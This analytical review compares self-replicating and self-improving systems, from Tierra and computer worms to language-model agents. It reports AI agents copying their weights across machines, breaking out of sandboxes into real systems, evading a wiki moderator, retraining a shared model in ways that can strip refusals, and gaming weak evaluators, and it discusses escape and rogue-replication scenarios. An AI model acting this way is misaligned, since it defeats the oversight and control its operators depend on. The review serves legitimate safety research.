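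Palisade's results make the forecast look plausible, and in one sense it had already come true. Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the 30-billion-parameter limit, copied itself through a chain of four machines in May. But it ran on servers with 80 gigabytes of memory on a single chip, 20 times as much as a TV box has. The two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters also show how quickly models can improve without getting larger. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy, while its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did so in 13% of runs.

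Even a small model that matched GLM-5.2 might be unable to spread through household devices. It would have to do the job on unfamiliar hardware, at that hardware's speed, and install its own weights rather than a smaller model's. If it were too large for one device, it would also have to split itself across several, which the researchers did by hand for the TV boxes. An agent would face these difficulties together, whereas Zhou and Freeman tested them separately. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), also reported that the experiments revealed significant challenges that temper the finding.

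### Objections and replies

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusions the day after they appeared. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the researchers had told the agents to spread, and that the target machines needed no password. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still had not demonstrated the claim in its headline.

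Kurtzer is right that no small model replicated across the test network. But the headline says only that models "may be capable" of it, and Zhou and Freeman state that small models still make mistakes when combining the steps. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) also reported that the tests were simplified and lacked some security measures.

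The objection that researchers told the agents to spread also applies to the Fudan and Palisade tests, apart from some of Pan and colleagues' further trials. Air and colleagues reply that they measured agents' ability to replicate, not their tendency to do so. The tests are realistic for the threat of a criminal releasing an AI worm, because the criminal would give it the same instruction. They are much weaker evidence about agents that spread without being told to. However, SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Claude agents with competing goals used self-replicating malware against one another.

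A more serious limitation is that the targets were unprotected, which inflates the success rates. Saxton notes that Zhou and Freeman call their results an upper bound for this reason. Air and colleagues concede that their targets lacked the monitoring and layers of defence that real companies use. They argue that breaking into machines is a separate skill, in which models are also improving, and that their main contribution concerns the copying that follows. In their tests, once Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a target, it left a working copy 83% of the time. If it could take control of only one real machine in 100, its overall success rate would be about 0.8%.

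The help researchers gave the agents also varied. The Fudan agents received access to a target, while Palisade's agents received a target's name and, in the case of the open-weight models, a plan for dividing the work. Such help makes success easier than it would be outside the laboratory. But Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task or tune the scaffolds to particular models, and someone determined to build a working replicator could do both.

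Outside experts have also pointed to the size of the models. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one said that copying a full language model, unlike copying a small worm, means moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's network, which would probably attract attention. Palisade's largest Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer's single packet. Transferring it at 100 megabits a second would take more than two and a half hours.

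Air and colleagues answer that companies working with AI routinely move files of this size, so the traffic would not necessarily stand out. This is convincing for the servers in their experiment, which need powerful chips and therefore mostly belong to such companies, but less so for a TV box, whose owner would not normally send a language model to other homes. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent avoided the large transfer between machines by having the target download the weights from a public website. The download would be just as large, but it would come from a site that many people use legitimately. The site's operator could block it, which would restore some of the central control that defenders lose when a copy is self-contained.

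## What kept these systems bounded and what let them grow

The table compares the main cases. Two columns show what stopped each process, one listing the limited resource and the other how the run ended.

| Case | What is copied | What changes it | What selects | Limited resource | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Programs, by their own code | Random errors | Competition for memory and processor time | 60,000 instructions of memory | Stasis, or extinction in two communities |
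| Avida | Programs, by their own code | Random errors | Copying speed, raised by nine rewarded functions | 3,600 cells and a fixed supply of processor time | At a preset time, with EQU in 23 of 50 populations |
| BFF soup | Programs, by overwriting one another | Programs rewriting one another | Survival in the soup | 131,072 programs of 64 bytes | After 16,000 epochs, with takeovers in 40% of runs |
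| Z80 soup with tasks | Programs, by overwriting one another | Programs rewriting one another | Survival, helped by passing arithmetic tests | 524,288 programs of 32 bytes | With the hardest tasks rarely solved |
| Digital Red Queen | Source code, by an outside program | GPT-4.1 mini | Simulated battles | 100 instructions per warrior | With gains shrinking from round to round |
| AlphaEvolve | Source code, by an outside program | Gemini | Evaluators written by people | Room for improvement in each routine | Still in use |
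| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's scaffold | The agent's own edits | A coding benchmark | Testing budget | After a preset 80 iterations |
| Hyperagents | A scaffold that includes the improver | The meta agent's edits | Fixed tasks and scores | Testing budget | Levelled off within a few hundred iterations |
| Agents with saved memories | Notes and skills | The agent's additions | Whether the agent finds and reuses them | Number of practice tasks | When practice ended, often with less safe agents |
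| Slammer | One 376-byte program | Nothing | Nothing | Bandwidth and vulnerable machines | With almost every vulnerable machine infected |
| Agent Smith | One altered image | Nothing | Nothing | One million simulated agents | With nearly all agents infected |
| Palisade's chain | Model weights and scaffold | Nothing | Nothing | One target per agent | Researchers stopped it after three copies |

The software that spread between real machines did not evolve, and the language-model systems that improved did not copy themselves, so none of the systems in the table shows what rapid copying and rapid improvement would do together.

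It is easy to see when a network is full, but harder to tell whether evolution has stopped producing anything new. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers still do not fully agree on what open-ended evolution means.

### Counting how long innovations last

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a statistical test in 1992, on the principle that a useful innovation persists. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, set out a later version. Researchers first choose what to count, such as genes, whole programs or families of species. Each of these components has a counter that rises by one for every time step in which the component exists. If D is the number of components present and Ā is their average count, then

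total activity = D × Ā

Three programs that have existed for 10, 40 and 100 steps give D = 3, Ā = 50 and a total of 150. A separate statistic, new activity, tracks components that have just lasted long enough to suggest they are useful.

Some components last only by luck, so the researchers also run a "neutral shadow", which has a birth or death whenever the real system does but picks the parent or victim at random. They subtract the shadow's activity and sort what remains into three classes.

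| Class | Diversity | New activity | Average activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptation | bounded | zero | zero | Echo with almost no mutation, or almost constant mutation |
| 2: bounded adaptation | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3: unbounded adaptation | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

Echo is a simulated world whose agents fight, trade and mate. It never reached class 3, the unbounded class, at any setting the researchers tried. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra did not reach it either.

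Bedau, Snyder and colleagues had already compared fossils with two simpler artificial worlds in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (1997). One of these worlds, Evita, resembles Tierra without parasites. Its programs made most of their gains in copying speed at the start, then drifted among versions that copied themselves equally well. In a fossil dataset of 7,111 families, by contrast, total activity rose faster than linearly over more than 500 million years.

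The fossil result has two weaknesses. Recent fossils are more plentiful, which exaggerates any rise. The fossil record also has no neutral shadow, so the researchers assumed that a family had to be well adapted to leave any fossils.

### A simulated world that passed the test

Alastair Channon's Geb was the first artificial system to reach class 3. Its agents have small neural networks, which grow according to inherited rules and control when the agents move, mate or kill. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon looked for faults in the test Geb had passed. The shadow drifts away from the real population over time and becomes a poor comparison. Average activity can also rise forever just because one component never dies out.

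Geb still passed after Channon corrected both faults by resetting the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps, adjusting each component's count separately, and using the median instead of the average.

Subtracting the shadow changed the result in a predator-prey simulation that de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) ran 20 times for *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in eight runs before the subtraction and in none afterwards. They judged the curves by eye, and counting species instead of genes might have given a different result.

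The test also misses new kinds of components, because researchers must choose in advance which components to count. Bedau and colleagues reply that a major innovation should still show up at the levels already being counted, as the first multicellular animals would in a count of cell types.

Whether growth counts as unbounded also depends on the definition. The 1998 definition requires a quantity to keep growing at least in proportion to time, so a logarithmic curve like those of Digital Red Queen counts as bounded, although it never stops rising. Under any definition, a finite run cannot prove that growth will continue.

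Finally, programs can persist without becoming more complex. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish estimated the complexity of Tierra programs as the number of instructions that matter to their behaviour. In a run that gave longer programs proportionally more processor time, programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their complexity did not rise. The 80-instruction ancestor had a complexity of about 70 instructions, while a later program of 397 instructions had a complexity of only about 34.

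### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict, so their definition does not require evolution or a choice of components. A system produces a series of things, such as designs or programs. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

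- Novelty: for any t and any later item T, there is a still later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: seeing more of the series always reduces the error in predicting a given later item.

A television showing random static fails the first condition because, once the observer has learned its statistics, the static never becomes harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second because earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one.

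Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from them, or for an alien expert, who finds nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that learns games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, as open-ended for about a month, after which novelty began to level off. They do not consider a language model trained on a fixed dataset open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn everything in the data.

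This definition does not measure the size or value of what is new. Each surprise need only exceed the last by some amount, however small, so a system could pass while its gains shrank towards zero. Similarly, the activity statistics record how long a component lasts, not how much better it is. A system could pass either test without showing runaway improvement.

### Limits on space and computing

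Raising a limit and rerunning the system can show whether that limit stopped growth. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon raised two limits: the size of Geb's world, which caps the population, and the number of neurons per agent. He ran 20 simulations for each combination of the two, some of which took years. He measured complexity as the number of different genes an agent uses to build its neural network.

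Complexity still levelled off when Channon raised only one limit, but it kept growing when he raised both. The growth was only logarithmic in the smaller limit, so doubling that limit from 80 to 160 adds about as much complexity as doubling it from 20 to 40. Channon et al. (2024), in *Editorial Introduction*, call faster growth in complexity the most significant challenge in this area.

More space did not help every system. Bedau and colleagues found in 1997 that extra resources did not seem to change the pattern in their two simple worlds. They suspected that living things keep creating new niches, which those worlds did not allow. Ray's networked Tierra offered more room and more varied conditions, and gained one new cell type.

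How much a shortage of computing power limits AI research depends on whether more labour can make up for it. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Whitfill and Wu of four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, which found that labour could replace computing power in a basic model, but not in one that accounted for the size of leading training runs.

### Copying errors and removal from outside

The two Tierra communities that died suggest that copying errors can end evolution. Echo provides a more controlled test of this. With almost no mutation, one type of agent filled the world and nothing new appeared. With almost constant mutation, children hardly resembled their parents, so selection had nothing to preserve. Moderate mutation allowed the agents to adapt, but their evolution remained bounded.

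The Code Red worm was close to an experiment on removing copies from outside. When its code allowed it to spread again in August 2001, it resumed growing exponentially, but more slowly. Removal must therefore keep the reproduction number below 1 for as long as working copies remain.

### Loss of diversity

A search can stall because all its variants become alike, even when it has plenty of room and good tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine made little progress without its archive, which preserved variety over time, and went further with it. Z80 programs in isolated groups solved only the linear tasks, but they got further when the groups were linked, which preserved variety across tasks. In each comparison, researchers changed only this one feature.

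Chen and colleagues describe the same problem in language models that set their own training tasks. The models tend to settle on a narrow range of tasks that earn rewards, and then have little left to learn from.

### Fixed tests and changing opponents

A fixed test stops rewarding improvement once a system meets all its requirements. Avida's nine functions are the simplest example. Adding tasks can extend progress, as when some Z80 programs in a larger set of groups evolved to compute sixth-degree polynomials. AdA also learned to play a wider range of games when its designers gave it more tasks or a larger neural network. These changes raised the limit but did not remove it, because people still defined the range of possible tasks.

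Changing opponents provide new tests automatically, and in Digital Red Queen they produced more general warriors than a single opponent did. But a new opponent can make old skills useless. Channon quotes Stout and Spector, who concluded that lasting innovation needs a test that is "always changing" while earlier innovations remain useful. Digital Red Queen partly met this requirement by keeping old champions in the battles.

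A system could also change its own evaluator. Chen and colleagues found at least five independent projects from 2026 that improve the evaluator along with the system it judges. They consider it an open question whether this prevents mistakes from reinforcing themselves or only moves them into the evaluator.

### Frozen models and editable improvers

Replacing the frozen model with a stronger one raised the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench without any further evolution. Stronger models also succeeded where weaker ones had failed completely, at editing agents and at copying models to other machines. But other people trained those models, so these gains came from outside the systems themselves.

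Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that improved a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds of further training without human help. It chose the data and methods, ran the training and decided what to keep. Its entry scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. The training changed the model's weights, but people had chosen the objective, and four rounds are too few to show whether the gains would grow.

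Hyperagents also did better when the meta agent could edit itself, but their progress still levelled off. Self-editing removed one limit, while the fixed tests and the frozen model remained.

Chen and colleagues cite a formal result that, under certain assumptions, revising itself cannot take a system beyond the class of problems it could already compute. The system could still improve a great deal, because ordinary programs that differ enormously in speed and skill can belong to the same class.

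### The cost of testing

The cost of testing limits how many variants a search can try, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's two-week run. A larger budget helps only if there are still improvements to find, and Hyperagents levelled off even in longer runs.

Chen and colleagues describe LEVI, a system that reduces the cost of search by keeping varied programs, sending each job to a model of suitable strength and testing candidates on the most informative examples. It matched the results of more expensive searches that relied more heavily on large models.

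### Does improvement depend on the strength of the evaluator?

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from most to least trustworthy: formal proof checkers, tests that run code, learned judges such as another language model, and a model's own confidence. Across their survey, systems with stronger evaluators showed stronger self-improvement. They call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law".

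One experiment in the survey supports the pattern directly. Models from three companies criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. When a single outside check was added in the third round, the revisions began adding more new information again. AlphaEvolve also fits the pattern, since its best results came on problems where a program could check every answer.

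A strong evaluator can reject false improvements, but other cases show that it cannot supply intermediate steps or keep the search varied. Avida checked all 32 digits of every answer, but no population evolved EQU when it was the only function rewarded. On the same benchmark, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained ten times as much with its archive as without it.

The pattern may also come partly from the choice of tasks. Code and mathematics have quick, reliable tests, so researchers can run many more experiments on them. Language models are also good at both. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same search on the same tasks with evaluators of different strength.

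The ranking does not apply to growth in numbers, because a worm has no evaluator. Ofria's Avida programs could get around his speed test, but they still had to copy themselves to survive.

### Physical limits, design choices and short runs

Only a few of these limits are physical. Finite memory, energy, bandwidth and machines rule out endless growth in numbers, but they do not determine the size at which a population stops growing. Tierra's memory of 60,000 instructions and Digital Red Queen's limit of 100 instructions per warrior were adjustable settings, whereas Slammer ran into the capacity of the Internet in 2003.

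Most of the limits on improvement were design choices. People set the error rates in the simulated worlds, and they held fixed Avida's rewards, the Hyperagents' tests and the models that wrote the edits. When researchers relaxed one of these limits, progress usually continued until it reached another. Testing limits one at a time can therefore mislead, as it did in Geb, where raising either of the two caps alone seemed to show that more room would not help.

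The Darwin Gödel Machine and Palisade's chain stopped because their runs ended, and many of the BFF soups that had no takeover after 16,000 epochs were probably also limited by run length, so these cases are weak evidence of a natural limit. Tierra's stasis and the Hyperagents' plateau are stronger evidence, because those systems kept running after progress had slowed or stopped.

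## How far the results apply to deployed language-model agents

Evolution stalled in Tierra, where Ray set the memory, the error rate and the rule for removing programs. A language-model agent working on a company's servers copies files almost without error, needs far more computing power than a Tierra program, and is modified by a model instead of by random mutation. People can also patch their machines against it. Some of these differences make runaway growth more likely, and others make it less likely.

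### Exact copies and rewritten notes

In Tierra and Avida, copying errors supplied new variants but also limited how long a program could be. They do not limit model weights in this way, because ordinary software checks each copy against a short fingerprint of the original and sends the file again if the two differ. This easily achieves the accuracy needed for even a 1-terabyte file, which holds 8 trillion bits. By the error-threshold formula, a lineage that reproduces twice as fast as its mutants could preserve a file that long only if copying changed fewer than about one bit in 12 trillion.

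Exact copying makes growth in numbers more likely, because the hundredth copy of an agent works as well as the first. It also slows evolution, because selection acts only on differences between copies, and their weights are identical. Variation must come from the agent's notes, its prompts, edits to its scaffold or further training.

The threshold can apply again when a model rewrites the text it passes on. Suppose an agent's notes contain 20 essential points, and each rewriting has a 2% chance of losing each point. About 67% of the rewritten notes are complete, so a lineage with a twofold advantage survives (2 × 0.67 = 1.34). If the chance is 5% per point, only 36% are complete and the lineage fails (2 × 0.36 = 0.72). An agent can avoid this by copying the file instead of rewriting it.

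### What a copy costs

A language-model agent can replicate without copying its model. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, considers agents such as those built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source scaffold. About 50 kilobytes of text files are unique to each agent, and the rest of its software is free to download. The agent can copy those files to a rented server and keep using a company's model.

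| What the agent copies | Size | Upload time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text files | 50 kilobytes | 0.04 seconds |
| The largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests | 119 gigabytes | 26 hours |
| A model with 500 billion parameters | 1 terabyte | 9 days |

Runaway growth is less likely if an agent has to copy its model's weights, because they are large. An agent that copies only text avoids this obstacle, but it depends on whoever runs the model.

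Both kinds of agent also need computing for as long as they run. If an agent pays for it, its reproduction number is roughly

R = (e − c)T/s

where e is what it earns per day, c is what its computing costs per day, T is the number of days before someone removes it, and s is the cost of setting up another copy. An agent that earns $12 a day, spends $10, lasts 30 days and needs $20 per copy can pay for three copies. If it earns $10.50, it can pay for only 0.75 of a copy and the population shrinks. Copies that offer the same service also compete for customers, so earnings fall as the population grows. Stolen computing costs the agent nothing, but gives the owner a reason to remove it.

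*Personality Self-Replicators* lists gig work, prediction markets and newly issued cryptocurrency among the ways people have tried to make agents fund themselves. Many attempts fail and some succeed, though the essay notes that hype makes the results hard to judge. According to the essay, agents should compete well on tasks they can do, because they can work for much less than a person.

### Changes proposed by a model

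A model can read an error message and correct the cause, so useful changes arrive much sooner than they would by chance. This makes improvement more likely, at least early on. *Personality Self-Replicators* adds that each agent would solve problems during its lifetime while selection kept the versions that spread best. The underlying model still limits what either process can achieve.

Model-written changes also have drawbacks as a source of variation. They can cover a narrower range than random ones, as Gurkan and colleagues found. Unlike random mutation, a model may also refuse, as Palisade's agents often did.

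*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wen, 2026) concludes that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. It finds no proof yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

### Defenders who adapt

Tierra's reaper followed the same rule from the first program to the last. People change their defences when they discover a problem, which makes runaway growth less likely than it would be in an undefended world. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes four places where they could intervene:

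- Hosting companies can shut down the servers, unless the agent hides or runs on a decentralized network.
- Companies that run models can block the agent's requests, but it may switch to another company or to an open-weight model.
- Banks can close its accounts, though cryptocurrency is harder to cut off.
- Security researchers can attack flaws in the scaffold, which its developers may meanwhile be fixing.

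According to the essay, shutdown could be anywhere from simple to very difficult. The essay's example of a persistent threat is the malware family Emotet. Agencies from eight countries seized Emotet's servers and made arrests in 2021, but the malware was spreading again within a year.

Incomplete removal can also select for copies that are harder to remove. Suppose each of 1,000 copies makes a new one every two days on average. Defenders remove 999 of them after an average of one day, but the other one has an inherited trait that lets it survive for four. The reproduction number is 0.5 for the common kind and 2 for the rare one. The population falls to about 19 in ten days, so the removal appears to be working. By day 28 it is back to 1,000, and almost every copy is the longer-lasting kind. Ofria's speed test had a similar effect in Avida.

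### Changes that agents made without being asked

The clearest example of an agent changing its own model unasked comes from a controlled experiment, not ordinary use. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), the security company Irregular used one instance of an open-weight model to run a coding agent and another instance of the same model to run an application the agent maintained. The application was supposed to translate plain requests into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented, and at first it scored 0% on test queries.

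Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training. The agent identified the shared model as the cause, trained it further and deployed the new version. From then on, the application and any new instance of the agent both used that version.

The setting strongly affected how often agents proposed retraining. They did so more often when they had the weights and training tools, and less often when the application's ordinary code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or files suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

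In related tests, Irregular showed that an agent's retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned. Retraining could also make the model memorize sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source. A safeguard like the refusals in Palisade's tests may therefore disappear as a side effect of maintenance. But the agent was repairing an application, so the experiment does not show that a retrained agent gets better at retraining itself.

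Deployed agents make smaller changes as part of their normal work. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that install tools, fix bugs they run into and write down what they learn. At the start of every session, each agent reads SOUL.md, a file that describes its personality and values, so an edit to that file changes every later session.

*Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study of live OpenClaw agents, found that an agent can make itself less capable by changing its own setup. One agent had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its entire email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the information was gone. The study also found that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, a kind of copying that involves habits rather than whole agents.

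*OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports a larger case, in which OpenAI agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and evaded a moderator's attempts to remove them. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), the agents used the wiki as a message board for solving tasks together. Notes shared this way could pass useful methods between agents outside the memory that developers provide. Neither account describes agents copying themselves.

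### When a sandbox fails

A coding agent's sandbox gives weaker protection than Tierra's simulated computer, because the agent runs real commands and only settings and permissions stop those commands from reaching other machines.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its testing partner, left test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic's prompt had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. The earliest incidents happened in April 2026. Anthropic found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. Two of the affected organizations had not noticed anything.

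Safety calculations often multiply the failure rates of separate protections. A network block and a monitor that each fail once in 100 runs will both fail once in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. Here one mistaken belief about the network affected many runs, and nobody caught it for months. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a separate AISI evaluation in which agents also took unauthorized actions online.

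A failed sandbox makes runaway growth more likely only if the agent can then reproduce outside it. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking out of a sandbox from full escape, in which an agent gets away from its developers' control altogether. By October 2026, agents had broken out of test environments and into other systems, but full escape was still hypothetical.

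### Would selection favour self-serving agents?

Some researchers expect selection to act on AI systems even if none escapes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that evolution needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet the second condition even without copying themselves, because developers build new systems from the designs and data of successful older ones.

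Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between countries will weaken safety measures and let selection largely determine which agents spread. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told not to break it, so it will tend to win business. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, unless better-designed goals, internal constraints or institutions counteract the pressure. "Selfish" here means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it.

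The argument relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any inherited trait changes in one generation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second measures how successors differ from their parents, for instance because a developer has retrained them.

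Suppose half of all agents are selfish (z = 1) and half are restrained (z = 0), and selfish agents leave 1.2 successors for every one that a restrained agent leaves. The first term is then 0.05/1.1, so the selfish share rises from 50% to 54.5% in one generation. After ten generations it is 86%.

Now suppose developers find and correct a share c of the selfish successors in every generation. Selfish agents persist only if

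1.2(1 − c) > 1

If c, the rate at which people detect and correct selfish agents, is 10%, the selfish agents' share settles at 40%. They disappear once c exceeds one sixth (about 17%), which is the error threshold again, with correction in place of copying errors. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on two numbers that nobody has measured: the advantage of selfish agents and c. Selection would also favour selfish agents that are hard to detect, which would lower c over time.

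*Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how selection works among deployed agents. It studied a live service where agents publish instruction sets for other agents to download and reuse. The service held about 1.5 million instruction sets from 128,000 agents. Agents earned credits when the service approved an instruction set, and more if others reused it. They mass-produced instruction sets, and 98% were never reused.

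The service's quality score was supposed to favour good instructions, but 35% of it came from figures the publishing agent reported about its own work. Another 15% rewarded freshness, so an item that nobody had used or reviewed could still get half the maximum score. More than 84% of the approved items had passed meaningless tests, such as a command that only prints a line of text.

This supports Hendrycks's point that a system may spread by appearing useful. It also shows that selection for real usefulness can be weak, which makes runaway improvement less likely. Among similar items, agents mostly reused the earliest, though these had also had the most time to attract users. Selection did not produce traceable lineages, since Ye and colleagues found 792,481 specific solutions but only 95 records of how a solution came about.

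Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human motives to software. Axios similarly interprets the sandbox incidents as models staying focused on their assigned tests rather than pursuing goals of their own. Both points count against claims that agents want to escape, but they do not rebut Hendrycks's argument, which does not depend on motive.

A harder problem for the argument is that it is unclear what would persist. Gorbachev points out in *Compound Agents Agenda* that researchers do not know what an agent treats as itself. Selection for weights that spread could favour different behaviour from selection for notes or scaffolds that do. In Irregular's experiment, the coding agent replaced the weights it ran on, which is hard to describe as self-preservation if the weights are the self.

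### How large could a rogue population become?

METR took up this question in 2024, and others have since proposed timelines. In a "rogue replication" version of the *AI 2027* scenario, self-replicating AI systems operate without human oversight from mid-2026 and reach about 100,000 instances by November. Of these, 70% try to earn money, 20% wage cyberwarfare and 3% have destructive aims.

Growing from one instance to 100,000 takes about 17 doublings. Over four or five months, that means one doubling every seven to nine days, far slower than the copying in Palisade's chain. The scenario therefore depends on agents continuing to find machines or money for months while people try to stop them, not on fast copying, and no test has measured whether they can. Full escape was still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October, so the forecast was at least some months too early.

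The results may still point in the right direction. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, quotes a prediction from a 2026 METR study that rogue deployments will become substantially more robust within months. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Defenders have decades of experience with worms, but those worms did not rewrite their own methods when a defence worked.

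### Spore.fun: an evolution experiment on the open internet

The Spore.fun project, which Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched in December 2024, has already combined copying, variation and selection outside a closed world. Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project in *Spore in the Wild*. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. An agent could reproduce if its token reached a total value of $500,000. An agent that failed within a set period, such as 14 days, was programmed to delete itself.

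The agents reproduced through a script that copied the parent's settings, randomly changed settings such as how often the agent posted or how it worded its prompts, and started the offspring. The agents ran in sealed sections of processors that even the hardware's owner could not inspect or alter. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) stresses that selection came from markets and online attention, not a benchmark.

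| Generation | Agents | Offspring per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The population grew for two generations and then collapsed. By May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. The others had stopped without anyone breaking into the sealed processors.

Traders known as snipers, some of them bots, bought up new tokens at the moment of launch and left little money for the offspring. A hastily written patch spread each launch across seven candidate tokens, but this hurt ordinary buyers. A later version launched tokens at random, monitored who bought them and abandoned the suspicious ones. Hu and Rong call this an arms race, which took only a few months. But people seem to have written the defences, so this is not evidence that the agents evolved them.

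The token's price was also a poor measure of ability. Speculators rushed into the first two offspring before either could have shown any skill. Hu and Rong suspect that open-ended evolution needs an open environment, but they acknowledge that five generations did not demonstrate it. Channon's Geb weakens their case, since it passed a test of unbounded evolution in a closed world.

An earlier project put a self-replicating, evolving program on a public test version of the Ethereum blockchain in 2022. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) reports that the system worked and presents it as a first step towards open-ended evolution.

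### What carries over and what does not

The condition for growth in numbers, that each copy leaves more than one successor on average, applies fully to deployed agents because the reproduction number depends only on copies and removals, not on what is being copied. Spore.fun's agents had a sealed environment to run in and a reliable script for reproduction, but their numbers still fell once each left less than one successor on average.

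Selection also tends to exploit weak evaluators in deployed agents. EvoMap's meaningless tests resemble GenProg's empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In deployed agents, as in the experiments, a variant can appear without spreading. BFF soups without combined code produced copiers that never took over, and EvoMap's agents published many instructions that almost nobody copied.

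The rates at which BFF soups had takeovers and Avida populations evolved EQU do not apply to deployed agents, because those rates depended on instruction sets, rewards and run lengths that have no equivalent in such agents. Tierra's stasis also does not show that agents on the internet would stop changing, because new software, users and defences keep altering their surroundings. Changes in the surroundings can make old improvements useless, so continued novelty need not mean faster progress.

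### What no experiment has tested

In Spore.fun, a script copied the agents, and random changes to their settings supplied the variation. Nobody has published an experiment in which agents copy their own weights, rewrite their own scaffolds and compete to survive on a defended network. We can't predict the combined outcome by multiplying the separate results, because self-improvement and spreading affect each other. An agent that uses computing power to improve itself has less left for spreading, but one good improvement could raise the success rate of every later copy.

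It is also unknown whether defenders or agents would adapt faster. Zhou and Freeman's agents got better at installation within a few generations of inheriting notes, but the devices they faced did not change in response. A test could have a security team patch the devices between generations and measure whether the reproduction number rises or falls.

Whether agents can spread and how often they would try to without instructions are separate questions. *Personality Self-Replicators* proposes testing agents with a range of personalities on both. The tests would record whether an agent can keep itself running on a new host for a week, how often it tries to, and whether it then makes a second copy.
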